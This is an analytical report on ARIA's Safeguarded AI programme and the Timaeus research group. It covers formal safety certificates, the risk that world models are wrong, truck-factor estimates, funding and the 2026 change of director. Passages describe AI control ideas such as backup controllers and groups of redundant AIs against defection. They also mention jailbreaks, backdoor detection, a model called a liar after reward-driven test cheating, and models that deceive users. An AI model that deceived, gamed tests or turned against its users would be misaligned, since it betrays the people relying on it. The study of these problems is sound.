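The thesis made some parts of the old post much more precise. One sample specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that anyone suffers harm they would have escaped if the AI had done nothing. For the machine-learning area, davidad described a way to safeguard a controller too complicated to verify in advance. Before each action, a fast checker confirms that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once, and it can recover because the previous check confirmed that it could.

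Davidad also set different secrecy rules for the tooling and the machine-learning work. The tooling was to be open-source so that rival companies and governments could check one another's certificates. The machine-learning work was to be done under tight security, because a method for making AI obey any specification would work equally well for a malicious one. He also assigned the question of who chooses the specifications to the machine-learning area, but ARIA later funded social scientists to study it as part of tooling.

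ARIA had planned to fund applications last. After public feedback on the thesis, it moved them up to second, so that people with real problems to solve could influence the design of the tools. ARIA says one of the resulting teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

### One document from 22 teams

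The other areas needed a common language with agreed meanings before an AI assistant could learn to write world models or a proof checker could check statements. ARIA therefore opened its call for theory proposals first, in April 2024, and wrote that most of the thesis depended on whether this work gained traction.

The teams were to jointly write a single "dissertation-length definition" of the languages for world models, specifications, neural networks and proof certificates. It would specify which statements are well formed and exactly what each one means. ARIA hoped for something comparable to Edgar Codd's 1970 paper on the relational model, which became the basis of most modern databases. Codd's paper let programmers who had never met him build compatible systems. A similar document would do more than any succession plan to reduce the programme's dependence on davidad for ideas.

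Engineers and scientists describe their systems in many ways, such as differential equations for power lines, Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places) for business processes, and Markov chains for random change. ARIA listed more than 20 such formalisms that the new language should ideally be able to express and combine. The language should also handle both known probabilities and possibilities to which nobody can assign a probability. It should accept several kinds of certificate, and it should represent a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. When someone edits one component, only the affected parts of a proof should need to change.

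ARIA asked each team to solve a problem that could plausibly prove essential to all this, without asking for a plan for the whole or assuming that one existed. It anticipated that "a cohesive solution will emerge". ARIA thought part of the problem was that mathematical modelling was divided into groups unfamiliar with one another's ideas. Team members were to meet every quarter and look for ways to make their work compatible. Twice a year, they would report in a confidential survey how useful the other teams' results were, so that ARIA could estimate how much each team added to the whole. In the second phase, one researcher would become lead author and write the definition.

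ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards and ended up with 22 projects. Several were in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that davidad favoured because it describes how to assemble complicated things from simpler ones. Vanessa Kosoy, who had helped develop the theory of uncertainty that davidad drew on in 2022, led another project. In August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of the projects as active and seven as closed. The closed ones included "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI", led by Ohad Kammar at Edinburgh. Its title comes closest to describing the shared language, though its contract may have ended on schedule.

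The 2024 plan scheduled the document for a phase ending in September 2026, and late that month ARIA still described it as an "intended output". Individual teams have produced results, and Ammann's thesis of May 2026 still includes the goal of a reference definition. But the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, earlier than the four years announced at its launch implied, so engineers would have little time to build on a definition that arrives late.

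The proof database is also unfinished. Davidad's thesis called for professional software that would store models and specifications, track changes to them and check proofs. An AI could submit a neural network with a proof of its safety, and if the proof was wrong, the database would return a counterexample or a useful error message. In May 2026 ARIA still described its list of requirements as "current thinking". By then it wanted a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof and that lets many AI agents work on separate copies and merge the results. In early December ARIA said it was still building and testing the toolkit as a whole.

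The two delays are connected. Under the 2024 plan, the software developers were to learn what to build by questioning the theorists. Until the definition is finished, they have no single text to consult, so they have to reconcile many specialists' answers or ask someone who has an overall view.

### Moving the doubt into the world model

A certificate guarantees something about the world model, which may differ from the world the AI acts in. If the ground by the cliff is icier than the designers believed, and the real chance of a slip is 1 in 5, the proof is still valid, but the robot's chance of reaching the edge is 1 in 64, about 16 times the permitted limit. Critics therefore object that the method only replaces doubt about the AI with doubt about the world model.

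Davidad had once made this objection himself. In the comments on his 2022 post, he recalled criticizing Russell's earlier proposals for provably beneficial AI on the ground that "the map is not the territory", but he had since come to think that people could make good enough maps. One commenter warned of "shell games", in which a designer moves the dangerous capability from one part of a system to another without making it safe. Another observed that an AI strong enough to find the required policy could also undermine the theorem's guarantee. If the model contains an error that makes a harmful policy look safe, a powerful search is likely to find that policy.

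In reply, davidad argued that people can audit a good scientific theory because it is short. He expected the world to have natural abstractions, concepts that any capable learner would arrive at, in which case the best formal descriptions might be "shockingly compact". If they were long, people could divide the work of reviewing them. He cited Google's software, which has billions of lines, each reviewed by at least three people. Most of the modelling would consolidate science that people already understand, and using a large set of models would absorb some of the remaining error.

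The programme thesis added two practical defences. Davidad preferred applications in which scientists already understand the phenomenon and the difficulty comes from how many parts are involved. He also wanted software to compare measurements with the world model during operation and raise an alarm when they disagree. On the icy cliff, the robot's designers would notice after a few dozen steps that it was slipping too often, but it might already have fallen.

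The reply is convincing for systems that engineers already model. Nobody can read a large neural network and see what it will do, but engineers can read a model of a power grid and test it against measurements, so it is better to have doubts about the grid model than about the network. But the whole model may not be short. The laws of electricity fit on a page, while a model of a national grid also needs up-to-date facts about every line, power station and rooftop solar panel, and checking the laws will not show an auditor that a panel is missing from the model.

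The reply is much weaker for davidad's largest ambition. He eventually wanted a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. Such a model would have to include how people and institutions behave, and no compact theory of that exists. Davidad thought current science left few gaps for an AI to exploit, but he called this an intuition.

### What was on paper by 2025

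By the start of 2025, a newcomer could read how the gatekeeper was supposed to work from beginning to end, what each part would pass to the next, and what made a good first application. Many of the components came from researchers in control theory and computer science, who had published methods for supermartingales and other certificates before the programme began. Davidad's thesis cited dozens of their papers. A capable group could have built a gatekeeper for a small, well-understood machine without speaking to him.

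The parts that would connect these components were mostly missing. Nobody had written a language that could describe a supply chain, a power grid and a neural network in the same proof. In an appendix to the thesis, davidad listed questions that might lead to one. In one question, he pointed out that computer scientists and AI safety researchers had independently discovered almost the same way of combining probability with deeper uncertainty, and asked whether someone could unify the two. Asking this required knowing both literatures well. The list gave theorists good problems, but it did not explain how the answers would fit together.

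As programme director, Davidad was also the point of coordination. The theorists could replace a problem that proved wrong or intractable, but they had to discuss the change with him first. The machine-learning team would have had to make the whole workflow run and would have discovered where the parts did not fit, but ARIA cancelled the team's award. The lead author of the shared definition would have had to settle many of the same questions in writing, but ARIA's published list of the 22 projects names only each project's leader and does not identify a lead author.

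## How many people each agenda depended on

By early 2025 Timaeus had a staff of eight, and ARIA had funded 22 teams of theorists. Some of these people mattered much more than others, so neither number shows how many an agenda could have lost before it stalled. Software engineers have a way to measure the same problem, which they face when a few programmers understand most of a project.

### The truck factor

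A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of the project with nobody who knows it well. The name comes from asking how many people a truck would have to hit to cause this. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) introduces the concept with an episode from 1994, when an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked users of the programming language Python to imagine that its creator, Guido van Rossum, had suddenly died. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to Python was its dependence on him.

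Their algorithm uses a project's record of changes to identify who knows each file well. It then removes the person who knows the most files, and repeats this until more than half of the files have nobody left who knows them well. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

To decide who knows a file, the algorithm gives each developer a score,

3.293 + 1.098F + 0.164c − 0.321 ln(1 + a),

where F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, c is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and a is the number of changes other people have made. A developer knows the file well if the score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ana creates a file and never touches it again, while Ben changes it nine times. Leaving the creation itself out of both counts, Ana scores 3.65 and Ben 4.77. Ana is at 77% of Ben's score and still counts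 as knowing the file. After Ben's tenth change she falls to 73% and no longer does.

Avelino and colleagues ran the algorithm on 133 popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The truck factor was 1 in 34% of them and 2 in another 31%. Linux had the highest, at 57. The result can depend heavily on which files are counted as part of a project. For Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, the truck factor was 250 with the thousands of installation recipes that volunteers have contributed and 2 without them.

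The researchers also asked developers whether their project would be in trouble if it lost the people the algorithm had picked out. Developers from 53% of the projects that gave a clear answer agreed at least partly. Most of the rest thought somebody else would take over. Several developers complained that founders still get credit in the score after they have moved on to leading or mentoring and write little code. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines a newer problem, that developers may not know a file well if an AI wrote their part of it.

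Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects to see what happens when the key people leave. Of these projects, 57% had a truck factor of 1. In 315 projects, everyone in the key group had left at some point, which the study defined as making no changes for at least a year before the project's latest change. Of those 315, 128 (41%) recovered by attracting new main developers. In 86% of the recoveries, a single new developer replaced the key group.

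About half of the recovered projects relied entirely on people who had contributed before the loss. Of the 33 new main developers who answered a survey, about half said they had stepped in because they used the software themselves. When asked what had helped, they most often named friendly and active owners or members. The most common obstacles were lack of time and access to the project's main repository. If research agendas are similar, people who already use the methods are the most likely to rescue one, and the originator can help by staying around for a while and giving them the access they need.

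Core developers who leave a project sometimes return. *Myth* (2024), which disputes that losing core developers is a critical problem for open-source communities, cites a study of 18 projects in which 45% of core developers disengaged for at least a year. Those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back. Avelino and colleagues warn that projects with financial support may behave very differently, since a sponsor can pay for replacements. Timaeus and Safeguarded AI both have money to hire people, so the 41% survival rate is a poor forecast for either.

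### Sixteen papers from Timaeus

Timaeus' *Latest News* listed 16 papers as of 19 January 2026. The earliest dates from August 2023, two months before the founding announcement, and the latest from 12 January 2026. Murfet wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 16 (69%), according to the online bibliography *Daniel Murfet*.

Hoogland co-wrote at least two of the other five. Another, a study of transformers that sort lists, has two authors, both surnamed Urdshals. Timaeus's list gives only the first author of each of the remaining two. Between 6% and 19% of the papers therefore have neither Murfet nor Hoogland as an author.

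Murfet was an author of eight of the nine papers up to April 2025 but only three of the seven that followed. Three of the four later papers without him are about sampling or about tracing a network's behaviour back to its training data. By late 2025, Timaeus had a productive line of work without Murfet as an author.

It is hard to tell whether this lasted. Murfet co-wrote two more papers that came out in January 2026, one with Wang and the other with Gordon and colleagues. He is also an author of a set of teaching notes from May and the September paper on reward models. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, which came out in November, does not list Murfet or Hoogland as an author. Its first author, Rohan Hitchcock, did the work at the University of Melbourne, where Murfet used to teach, and at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Hitchcock has since joined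 Resolution.

Leadership of the papers is spread more widely than Murfet's 69% suggests. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the 16 papers have 14 different first authors. Wang and Urdshals led two each, and everyone else, including Murfet and Hoogland, led one. By November 2026, Wang had led at least three, and Elliott and Hitchcock had each led a second. These counts are rough because mathematicians often list authors alphabetically, and a paper by "Chen and Murfet" may be an example.

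The truck factor for these papers depends on who is assumed to know them well. If only the first author does, the factor is seven, because Wang, Urdshals and any five of the other first authors would have to leave before more than half of the 16 papers had nobody who knew them well. If Murfet is the only person who fully understands the papers that bear his name, the factor is one, because his departure would leave 11 papers with nobody who does. Seven is closer to the truth for rerunning an experiment or explaining a proof, since Murfet had coauthors on all 11. The factor may be closer to one for knowing which experiment to run next.

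An author list can't establish how many people an agenda depended on, because it doesn't show who had the idea, who chose the problem, or whether the others would have found it by themselves. It can also omit people who helped, such as Murfet, who contributed to the work on Bayesian influence functions but isn't listed as an author.

Author order can also mislead readers about who led a project. The last place usually goes to a supervisor, and ML Anthology's *Murfet, Daniel*, an index entry for his peer-reviewed papers, lists him last on three Timaeus papers with five or six authors each. But Hoogland led the influence-functions project, and ML Anthology's *Furman, Zach* lists him last on that paper.

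### Hiring and training at Timaeus

The collaborators Timaeus named at its launch included Liam Carroll, Zach Furman and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. Carroll later led one of the 16 papers, and Furman and Farrugia-Roberts co-wrote others. Furman also wrote a guide to estimating learning coefficients and a set of exercises on the theory, so people other than Murfet were soon teaching it.

When a reader of Timaeus's announcement asked what advice the founders wanted, Murfet answered that he had plenty of experience supervising students, but that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem" and he was looking for people who had done it.

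By early 2025 Timaeus had doubled in size since its founding and expected to have up to 12 people soon. It advertised for two research scientists, an engineer and a research lead. The research lead was the most important hire for reducing dependence on Murfet, because that person would help set priorities and mentor the other researchers, while a scientist or engineer would mainly let the group run more experiments.

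A year later Timaeus was hiring again, but on hourly contracts tied to grants of six months to a year. It hoped to keep successful contractors if it could raise more money. Short contracts let more people use the methods, and some of those people may take the methods elsewhere. But six months is little time to learn how to choose a good problem, and when a contractor leaves, Timaeus loses any of their knowledge that wasn't written up in the paper.

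Timaeus trained people outside its staff mostly by bringing them together. In autumn 2023 it held a retreat in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne and a conference in Oxford. In 2025 it partnered with PIBBSS and another research group, Simplex, on a five-day conference in Berkeley, and then with two Australian partners on a programme of almost six weeks at the University of Sydney. The Sydney programme was for mathematicians who wanted to contribute but had no clear way into the subject. Murfet and Hoogland have both mentored at MATS. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, Hoogland was leading several of Timaeus's research projects and working on outreach and operations.

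*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026), a set of teaching notes from May 2026, is another step toward making the agenda less dependent on its main people. It sets out the theory behind the newer methods in one place and treats Bayesian influence functions as a special case of susceptibilities. Until then, a newcomer had to piece the theory together from several research papers. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers what protects a project against the loss of its main people, the most common answer was documentation.

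### ARIA's theorists

ARIA had less training to do because it mostly funded researchers who were already experts. If ARIA kept to the £3.5 million budget of its first call, the 22 projects received an average of about £160,000. That would be enough for a small group to spend a year on a problem close to its existing work.

Universities lead 16 of the 22 projects, and Oxford leads the most, with three. Two independent researchers lead one each, and small companies and research organizations lead the other four. The table compares the leaders of the projects that ARIA still listed as active in August 2026 with the first authors of Timaeus's papers.

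| | Timaeus | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of work | 16 papers on the January 2026 list | 15 theory projects active in August 2026 |
| People leading them | 14 | 17 |
| Most led by one person | 2 | 1 |
| Departures needed to leave more than half without a leader | 7 | 8 |
| Led by the originator | 1 | 0 |

The seven closures probably had little to do with the change of director in 2026. ARIA had marked at least two of the projects as closed by November 2025. The original contracts ran only until September 2025, and ARIA had told teams they would need to submit new proposals for a second phase. Some teams may not have applied, and ARIA may have turned others down.

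Many of the project leaders had their own lines of research before ARIA funded them and can return to them afterwards. Vanessa Kosoy is the clearest case. Her ARIA project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", has the same name as an agenda she had been developing for years. The project is one of the seven that closed, but her research group is still working. According to ALTER, the Israeli nonprofit that employs her, the group has funding from the British government and Open Philanthropy until about the end of 2027.

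Other projects apply established subjects, such as Petri nets and string diagrams, to ARIA's problem. Their leaders do not depend on davidad for their careers or for most of their knowledge. The agenda is more vulnerable than the researchers are, since most of them could return to their own work and leave the common language unfinished.

A truck factor of eight is therefore misleading here. In a software project, the danger is that nobody will be able to maintain files that already fit together, but ARIA's theory projects have not yet been combined. Losing the person who knows why the programme needed Petri nets might matter more than losing one specialist in them.

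### Who decides what the work is for

Davidad led none of the theory projects, so his departure would not change their truck factor. Yet the conclusion he reached about frontier models in late 2025 was enough to end the plan for a machine-learning team. Counting authors or funded teams therefore understates how much an agenda can depend on the one person who decides what the work is for, even when many people do that work.

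Few people at ARIA had an overview of the whole programme. Until 2026 they were chiefly davidad and Ammann. The core team that ARIA listed in December 2026 included davidad as technical advisor, Agustín Martínez Suñé as science and technology lead, and two members for operations and support. Martínez Suñé came from research on formal verification and machine learning at Oxford. With Ammann as director, three people now work across the whole technical programme, one more than before, but they still include davidad, who originated the agenda.

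Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, took the title of scientific director in August 2024 and held it for a time. His support gave the programme prestige and made it look less like one man's project. In principle, he could also have been a second judge of the work, with enough standing to contradict davidad.

But Bengio's role was to give scientific advice, and the programme director still chose what to fund. In June 2025 Bengio launched his own nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue a different design for safe AI. ARIA's December 2026 list of the core team has no scientific director, and its account of the handover to Ammann does not mention Bengio. How much he influenced the programme is not public, but the programme did not come to depend on him as it had on davidad.

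Timaeus's hiring notices show the group's direction better than its papers do. At the start of 2025 the group described its research areas broadly, as language models, near-term uses of SLT and theoretical foundations. In January 2026 it listed only spectroscopy, which uses susceptibilities to find structure inside a network, and patterning. Murfet co-wrote the main papers on both that month. The list did not include data attribution, the main subject of the group's papers that he did not co-write.

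This suggests that the research still followed Murfet's ideas when other people were leading most of the papers. It is weaker evidence that he alone made the choice, because Hoogland and van Wingerden wrote the notice, and other researchers, including Wang, Baker and Gordon, had led the work that made the two areas promising. They may all have agreed on the choice. Better evidence would be a case in which colleagues took the agenda in a direction its originator had advised against, but neither Timaeus nor ARIA has described one.

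## Who held the money and could change direction

At Timaeus the researchers chose their own projects, and several outside funders decided how long they could keep working on them. Safeguarded AI had its money from the start. Davidad decided how to spend it, with the approval of ARIA's executives, and in late 2025 he cancelled the largest award he had planned.

### Timaeus, from grant to grant

Timaeus began as a research project planned to last six months. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), the Manifund grant that started it came in August 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave another $455,000 that autumn. Hoogland told Manifund that the first grant had let the group start months earlier.

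In February 2024 Timaeus had enough money to last until October. It was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety, and its leaders expected to lose excellent researchers if this continued. By mid-2024 it had raised $800,000 since its launch, from Manifund, SFF and two other funds, and had enough to last until the end of December. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a request on Manifund, it asked for another $670,000 for eight months of work, and it received $80,680. About three-quarters of the requested money was for people, the equivalent of five full-time staff.

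One of the donors, Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI, explained his support in the comments. He was impressed by how quickly Timaeus had assembled a strong team, but he had not evaluated its research in depth and did not understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach would work. If it was a dead end, he expected Timaeus to recognize this and move on to something better. He also disclosed that he informally advised the group about once a month and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office.

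The team changed its plans considerably. The request had described four projects, and Hoogland reported on their outcomes in August 2026. The team never started the project on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model imitates them. It also did not build the planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, though other researchers later succeeded with Bayesian influence functions. A project on testing how models arrive at their answers produced nothing publishable under its original name, but some of its ideas went into the paper on compressibility. The last project, on whether training favours deceptive models, led to a position paper and influenced the work on patterning.

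Hoogland attributed these changes to a shortage of money and to the new priorities that come up in any research. The researchers could drop a project and explain why to donors afterwards. A donor who disliked the new direction could refuse the next grant, but by then the work would have changed.

In January 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended two grants for Timaeus's running costs. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) gives the total as $1,557,000, about 60% of the $2.5 million Timaeus reported having for that year. Manifund lists grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from the same funder in 2025, and the smaller figure is probably the two January grants combined. SFF and AISI also contributed, but Open Philanthropy was now Timaeus's main funder.

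Murfet left his post at the University of Melbourne at about the same time. While he held it, he could have kept working on SLT even if Timaeus had run out of money. From 2025 Murfet, who originated the agenda, depended on the same grants as his colleagues.

It might have been hard to replace a funder of this size. Manifund complains that funders of nonprofits tend to wait for one another to give, each hoping to save its own money. A commenter on Manifund's article recalled SFF grantmakers writing that they were less likely to support a project if they thought Coefficient Giving would. If many funders reason this way, a large grant can leave a group with fewer alternatives. In January 2026 Timaeus was still hiring on short contracts tied to its grants. Five months later its leaders joined Resolution, whose $160 million also came from Coefficient Giving.

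### A nonprofit to carry on the agenda

ARIA had £59 million for Safeguarded AI and planned to give about 30% of it to a single organization. The machine-learning area was to receive £19 million in two phases, and the first call for theorists had a budget of £3.5 million. That left about £36 million for everything else, including the applications and the rest of the tooling.

In the first phase of the machine-learning area, which opened in April 2025, ARIA offered £1 million to up to five teams. Each was to have the equivalent of one or two full-time people and spend three and a half months planning an organization. The second phase was a competition for the remaining £18 million, and teams without a first-phase grant could also enter. ARIA warned that it "may choose to fund zero teams" if it did not have enough confidence in any of them.

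The winner had to be a new or existing nonprofit based in the UK. ARIA did not let companies or universities run the work directly, because it did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. They could instead set up an affiliated nonprofit with its own board and legal structure.

The organization's researchers would make the AI assistants that davidad's thesis called for by training several copies of a frontier model for different jobs. ARIA required tight security and a board whose only task was to make sure the organization developed and released its technology for the good of humanity.

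Applicants had up to 10 pages for five technical questions and up to 40 pages for nine questions about the organization. For example, ARIA asked who would choose the board and how the founders would stop a later restructuring from taking the technology away from the nonprofit. Applicants also needed a plan for becoming independent of ARIA and conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

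Work was to begin in early 2026. In May the new organization would approve the requirements for the programme's software, and in the late summer of 2027 it would take over maintenance of the code. ARIA early on described davidad and Bengio as supporting the effort, but the organization would have had its own board and some of its own money. It would have done more than anything else in davidad's plan to make the agenda independent of him. It could have continued the agenda after the programme ended, whoever was then in charge at ARIA.

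### Stopping the call

By the application deadline of 1 October 2025, davidad had revised his view of what the programme needed. He told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also exceeded his expectations. He was judging by the last four or five models, so he did not think one unusual release had misled him. Since ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities he needed, a special team was worth much less to the programme than before. He thought it more likely than not that he would choose nobody.

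Close to the deadline, davidad mentioned this to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer. He had assumed it was too late to abandon the selection, but the chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Davidad quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, ARIA's chief executive, on a call soon afterwards. ARIA published davidad's account on 28 November, eight weeks after the deadline.

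ARIA's earlier warning had been about the quality of the applicants, but Davidad now doubted the value of the work itself, so even an excellent team would probably have been turned down. If he had let the process run, reviewers would have read long proposals and interviewed a shortlist for an award he did not expect to make.

Davidad wanted to expand the tooling instead, so that people could use it to check software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical systems. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, one with a mathematical proof that it does its job. It would protect connections in power, water and air traffic control systems that used to run on dedicated wires and now run over the internet. He expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought when he planned the programme, and engineers can test and improve software much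 faster than a power grid.

Under the new plan, Davidad hoped frontier AI companies would use ARIA's open-source tools to train their next models, since they need difficult tasks with reliable feedback. Faulty code can sometimes pass a set of tests, but a proof checker accepts only a proof that covers every case. Models trained this way would also be better at using the tools. ARIA would no longer have to pay for its own machine-learning team, but the agenda would depend more on companies that ARIA neither funds nor controls.

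### The applications call

Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of the applications area, which would have put the most promising uses of Safeguarded AI in physical systems into practice. ARIA again cited the pace of frontier AI. When it launched this area, it wanted to demonstrate a safer way to make the most dangerous systems available, because it thought developers might keep them off the open market. It now considered that assumption false.

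The existing teams kept their funding until their projects were due to end, and ARIA said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress. The nine teams lost the chance to compete for the next stage, but none of the money ARIA had promised them. One of them, led by HASH, is working with industrial partners to build and test its tools for pharmaceutical supply chains.

| Area | Plan in mid-2025 | After the changes |
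|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Shared language finished in September 2026, software a year later | Contracts unchanged, with more uses in view |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one nonprofit, from early 2026 to the end of 2027 | Cancelled |
| Applications | Two to four fields chosen in July 2026, products or pilots by the end of 2027 | Current projects finish, and new funding goes to cybersecurity |

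ARIA reviews applications to the programme's current cybersecurity call every quarter and warns applicants that it may make no awards in a given round, pause the call or close it early.

### A sound decision with a cost

Davidad's forecast has held up well. ARIA now describes AI agents that write software far faster than human engineers, and has built the programme around them. A new nonprofit would have spent £18 million and two years competing with much richer companies to develop many of the same abilities. A slower process might well have reached the same conclusion only after ARIA had signed the contract.

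However, the forecast was about AI models, and better models could not do everything ARIA wanted the nonprofit to do. The programme still needs somebody to maintain its software after 2027. It also lost an organization with its own board and outside donors, which could have disagreed with the director.

ARIA had planned to choose a winner using internal and external evaluators, interviews, and legal and financial checks. By davidad's account, it decided to keep the money after only a conversation and a call among four people, two of whom ran the programme. The lighter process makes some sense, because ARIA can still spend the money on something better.

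The decision was harder on the applicants. ARIA had asked them for up to 50 pages, donors willing to promise millions and, ideally, letters from people who would take jobs if the bid succeeded. Teams without a first-phase grant had to do all this at their own expense. Davidad, who made the decision, does not mention these costs in his account.

He made the forecast, but the technology chief suggested stopping and Gur approved the suggestion. Because everyone agreed so quickly, this case doesn't show whether ARIA's executives would overrule a director who was confident and wrong.

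Stopping was probably right, given what davidad knew. But it made the programme more dependent on whoever held his job, because ARIA gave up the nonprofit and did not replace it with another independent organization.

### The people above the director

When Gur approved the change, he was already due to leave. ARIA (2025) had announced his departure in June 2025, explaining that it had always intended the chief executive's job to be for a limited time. On 19 November, Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) reported that his successor would be Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who had held senior posts at DARPA. She took over in February 2026. By the end of April davidad had also stepped down, so both the director who ended the machine-learning call and the chief executive who approved that decision had left their posts.

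The new direction suited Fisher's background. At DARPA she had led a programme on formally verified software, which davidad cited in his interview as proof that such software could be made meaningfully secure. The reasons he gave for the change were about AI progress, and Gur agreed to stop the call, so the fit with Fisher's background does not mean he chose the direction to please her. But a chief executive who doubted formal verification could have cut Safeguarded AI back, whatever its director thought.

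ARIA's board also lost its chair, Matt Clifford. He resigned in September 2026, days after taking a job at the AI company Anthropic and after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The science minister, McDonald (2026), wrote to a parliamentary committee that Clifford would stay until 6 November but take no part in funding decisions that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA was also not to agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that time.

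This affected Safeguarded AI only slightly. Davidad had hoped that frontier companies would adopt the programme's tools, and for two months ARIA could not make a formal agreement with one of the most important of those companies. The more lasting consequence is that ARIA needs a new chair, whose appointment McDonald's department must arrange. Ministers influence who oversees the executives who can approve or refuse a director's plans, though they do not choose which proofs or firewalls the programme funds.

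## Replacing the originator: the 2026 change of director at Safeguarded AI

In *Term-limited by design*, published on 30 April 2026, ARIA explained why it typically appoints programme directors for only three years, or five with an extension. A director who has to leave soon has good reason to set clear goals, cut failing projects and put more into those going well. Directors then return to their own fields, and ARIA brings in people with other ideas and contacts. It plans to start a third cohort in May 2027.

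The claim that ARIA's programmes are "designed to outlive their founders" follows from the term limit, since someone else has to finish any programme that outlasts its director's term. ARIA contrasts itself with organizations that expect one leader to carry an idea from start to finish because they assume continuity produces progress. But a term limit only ensures that the director's post becomes vacant, and a successor's ability to take over depends on what the director and the agency have done beforehand.

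### The handover

Davidad had been director for almost three years when he handed over to Ammann in spring 2026. A two-year extension would have let him stay until the programme was due to end, so the rule did not force him out before then. ARIA announced that he had "decided to transition" to technical advisor after launching the programme and establishing its technical foundations, and gave no other reason.

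According to the same announcement, Ammann had helped run Safeguarded AI since before it began, and had "effectively been running" it alongside davidad. In July 2024 she announced that she was joining, after the first thesis and the first call for theorists had come out, so ARIA probably dates the programme's beginning to the start of funded research that summer. Even so, she had worked with davidad for well over a year and knew the research teams. Few research groups have a deputy with that much experience when their founder leaves.

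ARIA had less continuity above Ammann. Going by its *100 days in* (2026), Fisher had been chief executive for at most about ten weeks when davidad handed over. Ammann was one of the few people left at ARIA who had taken part in the 2025 decision to change course.

### Why davidad came to trust the models more

Davidad has changed his mind about AI risk twice. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview with Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recalled reading about intelligent machines at age eight and assuming that they would also be wise. He dropped that assumption after AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games, beat an earlier version that had learned from them. He concluded that an AI could acquire dangerous abilities without acquiring any human values. He designed OAA while he held this view, as a way to get useful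 work out of an AI that nobody could trust.

The second change came in 2025, and davidad explained it in two written dialogues the following January, while he was still director. In the first, *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, he and Alfour debated his claim that the best language models had recently begun to grasp what it means to be good, where earlier ones had only mirrored human values. He thinks goodness is a natural abstraction, like the concepts he had hoped to build world models from. He placed this shift in the models somewhere between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

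One reason he gave is that, in practice, the most efficient route to a capable AI has turned out to involve learning almost every human concept, including the moral ones, and working out more coherent versions of them. He still accepts that an AI could in principle be brilliant and amoral, as AlphaGo Zero was in its narrow domain.

He also cites research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code began to praise Hitler when asked about politicians. Davidad infers that a model represents good and bad conduct along a single internal direction, so training it on almost any virtue should improve its behaviour in general. The experiment is good evidence that bad behaviour learned in one area spreads to others. It is plausible that good behaviour spreads in the same way, but in the interview he said only that he thought a recent paper had found this.

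His third reason is commercial. He called o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, "a pathological liar" and blamed too much training that rewarded it for passing tests, which a model can sometimes do by cheating. Customers don't want a model that lies, so he expects companies to limit this kind of training.

Much of his confidence comes from talking to the models, and he admits that this gives other people little reason to share it. He told Alfour that his earlier self would have found it suspicious for someone to become more optimistic about AI by talking to AI. Alfour, who has fine-tuned many language models, found it suspicious too. He argued that people who spend hours with a model gradually take on its associations and tastes, and he would have given more weight to tests of how models behave in real moral situations. He also reported that models regularly lied to him.

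Davidad agreed that current models often deceive their users, but his claim is about where they are heading. The second dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, between Vals and davidad, distinguishes having reached a stable state from being in its basin, the region from which a system will drift towards it. A ball on the side of a valley is in the basin although it has not reached the bottom. Davidad thinks current models are in the right basin, so further self-improvement will probably make them better. He put the remaining risk at 5% to 8%, which he called unacceptable, and by July had lowered his estimate to less than 5%. He separately gave a 20% to 30% chance that power would become concentrated in a dystopian but not catastrophic way.

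Labenz suggested to Davidad that within a couple of years, an AI might do three months of work from a single instruction but have a one in a thousand chance of actively working against its user. Davidad thought this was quite possible and proposed having AIs work in groups. He said that if 20 of them each have a one in a thousand chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never defect.

The arithmetic supports Davidad if the AIs fail independently, because the chance that 11 or more of the 20 defect on the same day is then far below one in a billion billion. If all 20 are copies that fail for the same reason, the chance stays at one in a thousand a day, or about 31% over a year. Davidad proposes giving them different instructions and, ideally, using models from different companies. He thinks different instructions alone would probably be enough, but he offered no measurements, and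 his whole argument depends on that claim.

### Why he gave up on coordination

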